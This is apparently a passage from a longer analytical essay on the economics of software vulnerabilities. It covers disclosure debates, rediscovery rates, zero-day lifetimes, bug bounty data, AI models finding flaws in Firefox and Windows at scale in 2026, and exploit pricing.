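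Pooling all the flaws did produce a declining curve, though in a way that exaggerates the decline, because programs released late in the study had no time to reveal old flaws. Half the flaws on that curve come to light within about 2.8 years. (Rescorla's text gives 2.5 years in one place and three and a half in another.)

Rescorla argued that publishing flaws might not be worthwhile even if attackers would eventually find all of them, because most people would rather face a wave of attacks years from now than today. If future costs are discounted by 3 percent a year, publishing reduces the total cost only if discovery by an attacker would cost at least 12 percent more than discovery by a researcher. At a 12 percent discount rate, it would have to cost about 52 percent more. Rescorla doubted that the difference was even 10 percent, because attackers who use a secret flaw widely tend to get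 caught, by one estimate within about a month.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter used cleaner data from one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security. They traced each flaw back to when it entered the source code. Over 7.5 years and 15 versions, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 had been there since the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that the rate fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found 67.6 percent of the original flaws, which leaves about 42 still to be found.

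The decline was statistically significant but slow. Half of the original flaws that people reported took more than 2.6 years to find, and the true median is longer because that figure leaves out flaws not yet found. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of the effort spent looking for flaws, so reports could also have fallen because people lost interest in old OpenBSD code. OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful, so Windows or Solaris could have done worse over the same period.

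In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The improvement therefore seems to come more from fixing old mistakes than from making fewer new ones.

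In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had used to find vulnerabilities on a large scale. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 bugs in a single version of Firefox, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources that month. By comparison, people had taken seven and a half years to report 140 security bugs in OpenBSD.

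Firefox had been getting safer by the usual measure, yet it still contained hundreds of flaws that a better search could find. A falling rate of reports shows that one search method is running out of easy discoveries, but it is much weaker evidence of how many flaws remain for a different method to find. Vulnerability density depends on search effort, so Mythos raised Firefox's density even though the code hadn't changed. Mozilla, the defender, happened to be the one using Mythos, so it could repair the flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool.

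### Old code and new releases

In 2022, Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how long vulnerabilities lasted in several large open-source projects. They estimated statistically when the flaws entered the code, because tracing thousands of them by hand would have taken too long. Vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from roughly two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The vulnerabilities that developers fixed were getting older over time, partly because the code itself was aging.

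In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a post in an online discussion of the study, Dana (2024) quotes its finding of no evidence that developers introduced significantly fewer vulnerabilities over time. Dana wanted the work repeated with all of Chrome's security bugs, since the study covered only those with an entry in the public catalogue. Flaws that a developer's own testing catches quickly often never get an entry, so the published lifetimes may be too long.

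New releases have a different advantage, a quiet period before anyone publicly reports an exploitable flaw. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured this period, which they call a honeymoon, for 700 releases of 38 popular programs and found a median of 110 days. In 62 percent of releases, the honeymoon was longer than the gap between the first flaw and the second. They had expected the opposite, because ordinary bugs turn up fastest right after release, when the most obvious ones are still there.

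The effect is real but smaller than the name suggests. If flaws came to light at a constant rate from the day of release, the first gap would be longer than the second in half of cases by chance alone. In 2001 and 2004, it was longer in about 50 percent of cases. Many of the releases were also versions of the same program with the same flaws, so the 700 releases provide less independent evidence than 700 unrelated programs would.

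Clark and colleagues think the quiet period, or honeymoon, lasts until attackers have become familiar with the software. Of the first flaws found in each release, 77 percent also affected earlier versions, so at least one previous round of searching had missed them. Relative to the gap between the first and second flaws, the honeymoon was nearly twice as long when the first flaw was in new code. About a fifth of all releases, and about a third of closed-source ones, had no honeymoon because they shipped with a flaw that was already public.

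An attacker therefore gains from studying code that developers keep reusing, while a developer who replaces it gets a few months of relative safety. But replacing code also introduces new flaws, and the OpenBSD data suggest that old code is somewhat safer per line. The original code made up about 74 percent of the system on average across the 15 versions, but accounted for 62 percent of the reported flaws. Part of that difference may be because some of the new code handled security functions and attracted extra scrutiny.

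### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery matters because repairing a flaw hinders an attacker only if the attacker has found it too, or would have. Rescorla's data could not rule out a rediscovery rate close to zero. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for cases of rediscovery in Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes thank more than one person for reporting a flaw. Ozment checked with the people involved, or in their published reports, to rule out those who had worked together.

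Of 182 flaws from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited an outside reporter, 14 (7.7 percent) were found independently by at least two people. In one case, three people reported the same flaw within nine weeks. The true share is probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and a second discovery could show up only while the company was still working on a patch, which usually took less than three months.

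Ozment suggested several reasons why people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When somebody invents a new kind of attack, many people look for other places where it works. Between August and October 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in software libraries that process images. This makes Anderson's assumption that people search independently and at random too pessimistic for the defender.

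The best-known evidence on the other side comes from exploits that someone kept secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organization RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities and exploits from 2002 to 2016. They did not say who had supplied it, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The vulnerabilities had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before becoming public. According to a summary quoted by the blogger Durusau, a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted longer than nine and a half years. In a given year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the collection.

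These figures are hard to reconcile. If flaws became public at a steady rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13 percent would become public each year, more than twice the reported 5.7 percent. The quartiles are close to what a steady rate would produce, so an uneven rate explains little of the gap. It would be safer to treat 5.7 percent as one estimate from a small collection than as a constant for software generally. At either rate, someone with a stockpile of secret exploits can expect most of them to still be secret after a year.

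Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate the same year in *Taking Stock*, with 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities found at least twice within a year. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSL and Android, and counted how often developers' records showed a second, independent report. The rate for Android alone was about 14 percent within 60 days and 20 percent within 90.

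The studies used different time windows, which makes their headline numbers hard to compare. Comparing similar windows makes the gap larger, though:

| Source of the flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Share rediscovered in about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Private collection (Ablon and Bogart) | An outsider found the flaw and made it public | Less than 1% |
| Flaws reported to Microsoft (Ozment) | Another person reported it before the patch | 7.7% |
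| Flaws reported in Android (Herr and colleagues) | Another person reported it to the developer | 20% |

The results probably differ mainly because the studies drew on different kinds of flaws. A collector of exploits wants flaws that nobody else has, and drops or never acquires those that become public quickly. A bug tracker receives flaws that many people are finding at the same time with the same tools, often in recently changed code. It can also record a duplicate only before a fix becomes widely known, when interest in that part of the code may be highest. The private collection includes years when perhaps nobody was looking at the relevant code.

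A government deciding whether to keep an exploit would most like to know how often two hostile parties secretly hold the same flaw, but neither group measured this. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND figure and suggests that data on public disclosures could overstate the risk from rival spies. The data could also understate that risk, because it never includes rivals who find a flaw and use it quietly.

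Even the lower estimate is better for defenders than Anderson's example. If other people would find 5.7 percent of flaws within the year, a defender has to repair about 18 to prevent one rediscovery, or five if the rate is 20 percent. In Anderson's example, where the attacker finds one flaw in a million each year, the defender would have to repair about a million.

### Whether AI models find the same flaws

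Garfinkel and Dafoe hoped, for defenders' sake, that automated tools would find the same flaws more often than people do. David and Gervais (2026) ran a small test relevant to this in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They asked three other models to find six vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg that public evidence linked to Mythos. Each model got three attempts per flaw, with read-only access to the source file that contained it and no internet connection.

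The models found the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 accounted for five, Claude Opus 4.7 for one and Kimi K2 for none. All 54 attempts together cost about $152. (The methods section gives the identifier of a May 2025 Claude model for what the results call Opus 4.7, so that score may belong to a much older model.)

GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and one of the FFmpeg flaws in two, while no model found any of the other four flaws when assigned to look for it. The models proposed 53 candidate flaws, and most of the wrong ones were plausible problems elsewhere in the same file. These results look like a mixture of easy flaws that almost any capable searcher finds and hard ones that only the strongest finds, whereas Anderson assumed that every bug is equally hard to find.

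If that pattern is general, overlap depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. A defender with a model as good as the attacker's will usually find the easy flaws first and some of the same hard ones. An attacker with a stronger model will find flaws that the defender doesn't. But David and Gervais gave each model only three tries at each flaw, while Anthropic's search used far more attempts and ranked files before examining them. Larger budgets or newer models may well produce much more overlap.

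### The race after discovery

Rescorla had relied on an estimate that attackers keep a vulnerability secret for about a month. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the security firm Symantec later measured how long attackers exploited vulnerabilities before they became public (*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, 2013). They started with known vulnerabilities and antivirus signatures for files that exploited them, then searched historical records from 11 million computers for any of those files that had appeared before the vulnerability became public.

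They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011, and nobody had previously known that 11 of them were zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. According to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure*, the shortest lasted 19 days and the longest 30 months. Eighteen cases is a small sample, and it leaves out flaws that never became public and attacks that never touched a monitored computer. Even so, ten months is a long time for attackers to exploit a flaw secretly, which suggests that C_priv is larger than Rescorla supposed.

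The same study also gave Rescorla some support. The Register (2012) reported that the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure, so C_pub is large too, at least by number of attacks. A private attacker probably chooses more valuable targets than someone who scans the whole internet with a published exploit, but the study could not compare the damage from the two.

Attackers have become faster at using published flaws. Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 32 in 2021–2022 and 5 in 2023. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploitation, found that attackers exploited about 29 percent of the flaws first seen under attack in 2025 on or before the day those flaws were published, up from about 24 percent in 2024. Many organizations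 patch much more slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

These averages describe only the flaws that attackers chose to exploit, a small minority. In November 2026 Clubic reported, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the year's total had already passed 100,000, largely because of AI. VulnCheck, which can count only attacks that somebody notices, put the share exploited at about 1.4 percent, roughly the same as before. Because the number of recorded flaws doubled, a steady share means that about twice as many were exploited.

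Pesoli and colleagues report that Google counted 90 zero-days in use by attackers in 2025. They also report that Verizon that year attributed 20 percent of the breaches it studied to exploited vulnerabilities and 22 percent to stolen or abused credentials. If attackers can get in with stolen passwords, making software flaws easier to obtain may not raise the number of break-ins very much.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, tested what happens when attackers and defenders can both move quickly. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and the PHP developers shipped emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that after word leaked early, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites,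 because many people feared that attackers using AI would be ready before website owners had installed the fixes.

Five days later, SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. Attackers therefore had working exploits within days. Site owners avoided a disaster in that period at least partly by patching fast and, in some cases, by going offline, which is an expensive defense. One case can't show how often defenders would protect their sites in time, and smaller sites without a security team may have stayed exposed for much longer.

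### Removing a whole class of flaws

Each of these races concerns a single flaw. Android shows what can happen when developers stop producing a common kind of flaw, in this case memory-safety flaws. These occur when a program reads or writes memory it should not access, as in the stack overflows that Anderson hoped a new compiler would eliminate. Programmers using C and C++ must avoid these flaws themselves, while the compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could contain one.

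Google left most of Android's old code alone and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, according to Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share had dropped below 20 percent.

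The share fell that far even though millions of lines of old C and C++ stayed in place. Vander Stoep and Rebert's explanation is that most memory-safety flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and repair those in older code. The number of flaws therefore falls once developers stop adding new ones. Using vulnerability lifetimes measured by Alexopoulos and colleagues and by Google, Vander Stoep and Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

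A falling share of memory-safety vulnerabilities could also mean that other kinds of flaw became more common. Google's comparison of its Rust code with its C and C++ code is better evidence. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

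Switching to Rust seems to have cost little and may have saved money. Vander Stoep reported that developers withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25 percent less time reviewing them. Google did not publish the cost of training programmers and building tools, so the total cost is unknown. An attacker who specialized in memory errors now has to search older code or learn to exploit something else. Few examples come closer to the cheap, broad repair that would be evidence against an attacker advantage. The switch took Google years, and it worked because the developers knew exactly what kind of mistake they wanted to prevent.

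### Which side the record favors

The strongest support for an attacker advantage comes from secrecy. When an exploit stays private for years, or an attack goes unnoticed for ten months, the attacker can reuse one discovery many times, and most of the defender's repairs during that period will fix other flaws. Slow patching adds to the advantage because attackers who find no flaws themselves can still exploit those that defenders disclose. This delay is partly an organizational problem, and vendors can avoid much of it by updating their users' software automatically.

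The OpenBSD record and the higher rediscovery rates count against Anderson's view that defenders' work barely reduces the number of flaws attackers can find. The Firefox evidence makes the OpenBSD result less reassuring, because it shows that a new search method can turn up more flaws after they seemed to be running out. Android is the best evidence for defenders, since Google slowed the appearance of new flaws and did not have to find each one before an attacker did.

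Most of these studies measured time or counted flaws, but an attacker advantage in the strict sense is about money. A vulnerability can last seven years because it is very expensive to find, for attackers as well as defenders, or because nobody bothered to look, in which case it may be cheap to find. Its lifetime alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

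## What bug bounty records show

A bug bounty is a payment by a system's owner for a reported vulnerability. Bug bounty records therefore include prices, unlike data on vulnerability lifetimes. Each payout shows what a defender was willing to pay to learn about a flaw, and a program's history shows whether people kept finding flaws at the same rate.

### From report to payout

A company that runs a bounty program publishes a list of rewards and a scope, meaning the products people may test and the kinds of flaw that count. Outside researchers, or bounty hunters, search within that scope and send in reports, usually with steps for reproducing the problem. Employees then check each report, which is known as triage. If the flaw is real and nobody has reported it before, the company pays the hunter, and its engineers write, test and release a fix. Later reports of the same flaw are duplicates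 and normally earn nothing. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne to run their programs.

The monthly number of reports can show whether flaws are running out, and the number per hunter can show whether the same people keep finding them. Researchers can use duplicate reports to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered, as Herr and colleagues did for Android. Payouts show what a defender pays for a finding, but not what the hunter spent to get it.

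All of these measurements depend on what hunters choose to report. The records omit hunters who search for a month and find nothing, as well as flaws sold to exploit brokers, who may pay far more than the software's owner. The monthly count can also rise because the company raised its rewards or added a product to the scope, and fall because hunters left for another program. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites evidence that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from those that hunters report. A program could therefore receive few reports while attackers still had plenty of flaws to use.

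### Whether hunters run out of bugs

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for two browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Mozilla paid a fixed reward of $3,000 per flaw. Google paid less on average, about $1,160, but occasionally paid much more. Bounty hunters reported 28 percent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's.

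Each program cost about $190,000 a year, not much more than the roughly $150,000 the study assumed for one browser security developer, including overhead. Network Computing reported that paying outsiders was between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring people to do the same work. That comparison counts only the rewards, not the work of the employees who had to check the hunters' reports and fix the flaws.

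Most recipients had earned only one reward. They may have found everything they could, or a single payout may not have been enough to keep them searching.

Evidence on yields over time comes mainly from websites. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, used public data from HackerOne and from Wooyun, which Penn State called the predominant program of its kind in China. They found that reports were declining at a considerable number of the organizations on HackerOne, which is what we would expect if flaws were running out. Changes in rewards could also affect the trend, since a regression showed that organizations offering more money received more reports. But Oyama and colleagues cite a later estimate, based on more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programs, that the typical program attracted few extra reports by paying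 more. If so, changes in rewards probably explain only a small part of the decline.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2016) studied 35 HackerOne programs and found that discoveries fall off after a program launches. It also found that each hunter finds a limited number of bugs, while more hunters find more. A hunter who has found the easy bugs in one program therefore does better by moving to a new one than by searching the old one harder. The old program has to attract newcomers, who bring different skills and notice bugs its veterans missed.

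A calculation with invented numbers shows how both findings can hold. Suppose a website has 100 bugs and each hunter can spot a random 10 of them. Five hunters will together find about 41 bugs, and 20 hunters about 88. The first hunter finds 10 new bugs, but the twentieth adds only one or two. By then the veterans have already found every bug they can spot, so a company that looked only at their results would wrongly conclude that the site had no bugs left.

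Wooyun's records fit this pattern of many people contributing a little each. Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* describes a related study in which 3,254 researchers reported 16,446 vulnerabilities, about five each, and top contributors supplied only 2 to 4 percent of the reports. Contributions on HackerOne are apparently much less equal. Its chief executive, Marten Mickos, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* that top performers are "orders of magnitude more productive than newcomers", although many newcomers rise quickly. If a program lost a few such top performers, its reports could fall sharply even though most of its flaws remained.

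Yields do seem to fall, then, for a given program and a given group of hunters.

### AI models as newcomers

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files over two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity. The other 90 may still have described real bugs, since not every bug affects security. Firefox's bounty hunters had earned 190 rewards in the three years that Finifter and colleagues studied, or slightly more than one a week. Claude averaged 11 accepted vulnerabilities a week, even though people had by then been searching Firefox for many more years.

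The increase from those 22 bugs to the 271 that Claude Mythos Preview later found in Firefox 150 was only partly due to a better model. Mozilla also connected Mythos to its existing system for fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. The combined system ran many searches in parallel, tested the possible bugs the model flagged, removed duplicates and sent the rest to the people who triage and fix bugs.

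Mozilla's engineers could also see where Mythos had failed, which bounty records never show. The model repeatedly tried one general way of breaking out of the browser's restrictions, and an earlier change to Firefox's design blocked it each time. That is some evidence of a broad repair, since one change defeated many separate attempts.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tracked how each model's yield changed during a search. They gave seven models 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without source code or hints about where flaws might be. Each model could write up to 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) per component. A finding counted only if it made a fresh copy of Windows crash.

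Grok 4.7 found 18 flaws across the 12 components in its first million tokens per component, 6 in the second million and 1 in the third. GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43 over the same intervals. Sol was still finding flaws about as fast as when it started, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from Grok's results alone that the components were nearly free of flaws.

The models also missed flaws in code they had read. Of the 110 findings that still worked on a version of Windows released nine months later, 77 were in functions that another model had already inspected without reporting a flaw. Together, the seven models found only 58 of 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026, while others found the 170 that the models missed.

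### The cost of an accepted finding

A model's report is only a candidate until someone confirms it, and a confirmed flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it. Pesoli and colleagues separate these costs. Leaving out the optional work of proving that a flaw is exploitable, the cost of each accepted vulnerability is

(G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

where G is the cost of generating candidates, V of validating them, R of preparing repairs, and T of reviewing and releasing the repairs. N is the number of candidates and s the share that turn out to be real vulnerabilities. For the first Firefox search, N was 112 and s was 22/112, or about 20 percent.

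Anthropic did not publish what that search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues used assumed ranges:

| Stage | Assumption | Cost per accepted vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | $5,000 to $20,000 for the whole search | $227 to $909 |
| Validating them | 0.5 to 2 hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour | $255 to $2,545 |
| Repairing, reviewing and releasing | No estimate | Unknown |

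The assumed cost of the search is at least plausible. Anthropic reported that a thousand runs of Mythos on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Each finding therefore cost at most $833 if there were 24 of them, or $417 if there were 48. The run that found the best-known OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Even $909 is less than a third of the $3,000 that Mozilla used to pay a hunter for a flaw in Firefox.

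Validation could easily cost more than the search. Reviewers read about five reports for each vulnerability they accepted, and eight for each severe one. That is a good ratio by the standards of bug bounties. According to a blog post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, only 4 to 5 percent of submissions to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub were eligible for payment. Eligibility for payment may be a stricter test than Mozilla's, however.

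The missing repair cost matters most as search gets cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that each accepted vulnerability costs $500 to generate, $1,000 to validate and $2,000 to repair and release, or $3,500 in all. If search becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to $3,050, a saving of 13 percent. Now suppose that the cheaper search also produces reports that are half as likely to be real. Each accepted vulnerability then costs $100 to generate and $2,000 to validate, and the total rises to $4,100, which is more than the defender paid with the original search.

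Validation is taking less human work too, at least for some flaws. Kim and colleagues had a program replay each of 334 reports and a model judge the results. People later corrected only 10 of the model's verdicts. This works well when a flaw makes a computer crash, because a crash is easy to check. It would be harder with a flaw that lets one customer see another's invoices, since the program runs normally and someone has to know which requests it should have blocked.

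Models can also draft repairs, and Mozilla valued the test cases and proposed patches that Anthropic included with its reports. But a maintainer still has to decide whether a patch breaks something else. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a person can easily review one security fix by hand but would find it hard to keep track of a hundred that each change how a program behaves.

### Reports without repairs

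AI-assisted search can produce bug reports faster than people can deal with them. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in open-source software, where AI models can multiply the reports about a project without giving its maintainers more time or money to check them and fix the bugs. Even false reports can take up an expert's time. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in one month, but it employs security engineers and has a system for releasing updates.

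Many open-source projects depend instead on volunteers, who may have to spend an evening checking whether a plausible report is true. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports. Pesoli and colleagues think whoever runs the search should also pay to validate the findings and prepare patches before contacting the maintainers. This would put much of the cost on companies that can afford it, although volunteers would still have to review every patch.

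Microsoft's record is more encouraging because it suggests that a large vendor repairs the worst flaws first. Kim and colleagues ran their search on a version of Windows from December 2025, then tried each finding on the version from September 2026. Of the 64 findings that could have let an attacker take control of a machine, 54 no longer worked, 48 of them because Microsoft had repaired the flaw. Of the 70 that could only crash the machine, 50 still worked. A count of unfixed flaws can therefore overstate the danger of a backlog, since many of the flaws may be minor.

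Large companies have also responded by changing what they pay for. In April 2026, Google revised its Android and Chrome rewards to favor the kinds of reports it found most valuable. Pesoli and colleagues read this as a response to cheap AI-assisted discovery. They expect programs to pay less for suspicions and more for reports that include a reliable demonstration, a test and a proposed repair. Google paid bounty hunters more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40 percent more than in 2024. That growth alone doesn't show whether Google's software became more or less secure, because Google may have received more reports, received reports of worse flaws, or offered more money.

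### Rules against spam

Bounty platforms have tried to limit the number of reports they receive. Bugcrowd cited a 334 percent increase in its queue over three weeks. Some platforms now require a refundable deposit with each report or limit how many reports a newcomer can send. GitHub requires a working demonstration for reports to its own program. Such rules can also turn away good reports. The security firm GitGuardian reported private keys that had leaked onto the internet. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because GitGuardian had not proved the keys could be exploited, which would have required carrying out an attack.

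Oyama and colleagues built a model to find out when such rules help the company whose software is at risk. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. If a researcher wins, the company pays a bounty, and if an attacker wins, it suffers a breach. Researchers take part only if their expected reward covers the cost of searching plus the trouble of following the rules. Attackers never use the platform, so its rules cost them nothing. The company's total cost is

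breach damage + bounties + β × E

where E is the researchers' combined search effort and β is the cost of handling the reports that each unit of effort produces.

Stricter rules cause some researchers to leave. The company then has fewer reports to handle and fewer bounties to pay, but attackers find more of the bugs first. In the main example, the number of researchers falls from about 26 to 9. If handling reports costs nothing, the company's total cost rises by 9 percent. The rules break even when the handling cost, β, is about 0.21, and they reduce the total cost by 6 percent when it is 0.4. The break-even point is higher for companies with more to lose from a breach. Tripling the damage from each breach, for instance, raises it from 0.12 to 0.21.

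A platform might not notice the harm when researchers leave, because those who stay face less competition. Each one's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7 to 2.3 percent, so the platform's statistics per researcher improve even as the software becomes less safe.

Oyama and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in the model. All of its reports come from genuine searching, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules, which platforms introduced to stop spam. Its main example also assumes attackers so well motivated that they win most races. With less motivated attackers, the break-even point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, which makes the rules look better. The model is good evidence that driving away researchers has a drawback, but it can't show whether the benefits of the actual rules outweigh it. In the main example, a company that adjusts its own bounties gains nothing from the rules,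 because it could reduce the number of researchers just as well by paying less.

### Who gains from cheap discovery

Kim and colleagues' benchmark shows that bugs can now be worth far more than they cost to find. They valued each finding at the highest general award that Microsoft's bounty program offers for its type, from $500 for a simple crash to $8,000 for a flaw that lets an ordinary user take over the machine. By that measure, the seven models' 248 findings were worth $661,000, and the models cost $26,023 to run.

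The real margin is smaller because the total counts a flaw once for each model that found it, and the cost leaves out the virtual machines and the checking. Microsoft had also blocked more than half of the findings by September. The 70 distinct flaws that still worked would earn $131,000 at the same maximum awards. That is still five times what the models cost, so hunters have good reason to keep sending reports until Microsoft lowers its rewards or no longer has enough staff to review them.

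Attackers can run the same searches. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 19 of the findings for a total of $208, and because its weights are open, anyone can run it without the developer monitoring how they use it.

Whether easier discovery helps defenders depends mostly on how many flaws they can repair. Suppose a project's maintainers can repair 20 flaws a month and friendly searchers report 10. If a new model raises reports to 20, the maintainers repair twice as many flaws and the software gets safer. If it raises reports to 60, the maintainers leave 40 flaws unrepaired each month, and an attacker using the same model may find any of them. Reports beyond the first 20 help the maintainers only by giving them a better choice of what to repair, while the attacker's search keeps getting easier.

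*The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which summarizes research by HackerOne with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, is more optimistic. It concludes that paying for better discovery tools is a more efficient way to shrink attackers' stockpiles of zero-days. HackerOne sells bounty programs, so this conclusion does not obviously serve its interests. But finding a flaw shrinks a stockpile only after someone fixes the flaw and users install the update.

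After finding a flaw, attackers still have to build a working exploit, which is expensive. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version with some security features removed. The browser's other defenses would have stopped them. Finding flaws cheaply doesn't remove the attacker's cost of building exploits or the defender's cost of repair, though better models may reduce both.

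By the illustrative figures above, a defender pays $3,050 to remove one flaw, while an attacker can find another for $50 plus the cost of exploiting it. While hundreds of flaws remain, this cost difference probably gives the attacker an advantage in the strict sense, and cheaper searching increases it. But repairing all 271 Firefox bugs at that price would cost about $830,000, which a large software company can afford. An attacker with the same model would then find far fewer flaws in that code, and would need a better model or newer code to find more.

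When bugs are easy to find, companies that can repair nearly everything their tools find gain an advantage over attackers, but the many projects that can't do so become easier to attack. A developer who runs an AI model on its own servers has the money for repairs and can update every user at once. But a jailbreak saves the attacker the work of building an exploit, so the developer has to compensate with repairs that are fast, broad and lasting.

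## What exploit prices show

Companies pay bug bounties so they can repair flaws, while spy agencies and criminals want the flaws to stay open and pay for working exploits, often along with the seller's silence. Because attackers rarely publish what their research costs, exploit prices are one of the few clues to how expensive a well-defended product is to break.

### Price as a measure of security

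Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's cost to break as the least anyone can expect to spend to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already judged codes this way, by estimating what an attacker with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods would have to spend. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can safely protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can use the same attack on ten or more victims.

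Schechter wanted to use a market to estimate the cost of breaking a product. A company can put an upper bound on that cost for a rival's product by offering a reward for the first working exploit. If a tester sells one for $20,000, a criminal could have bought it at the same price, so breaking the product costs no more than that. To get a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. If nobody comes forward at $50,000, presumably nobody can find another vulnerability for less.

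The company can avoid overpaying by starting with a low reward and raising it gradually, since a tester who waits for a better price may lose the sale to someone else. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) treated the scheme as an auction and used auction theory to improve it.

The lower bound is less reliable than the upper one. Testers have to pay for a search before they know whether they will find anything, so some will ignore even a generous reward. A better search method can also suddenly reduce the cost, as Mythos probably did for Firefox.

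### What else goes into a price

Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, usually to governments. Their prices aren't meant to measure security, and they depend on more than difficulty. Pesoli and colleagues list five influences: how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the sale is exclusive and meets the buyer's operational needs, the legal risk, and the available alternatives.

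The researcher Charlie Miller described an early example in 2007. A US government agency offered $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version of the system, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. The highest offer was eight times the lowest, although Miller's work was the same whoever bought the exploit. These figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI agents compiled from court records, leaks, price lists and press reports. The collection is useful, but less reliable than its sources.

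Higher demand can raise the price of an exploit even when the product gets no harder to break. Suppose three teams can each build one iPhone exploit a year, at costs of $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. If brokers want only one, the cheapest team can win the sale at just under $2 million. If they want three and pay everyone the same, the price has to reach at least $4 million. The market price rises because buyers now need the most expensive team, but Schechter's cost to break stays at $1 million because it depends only on the cheapest one.

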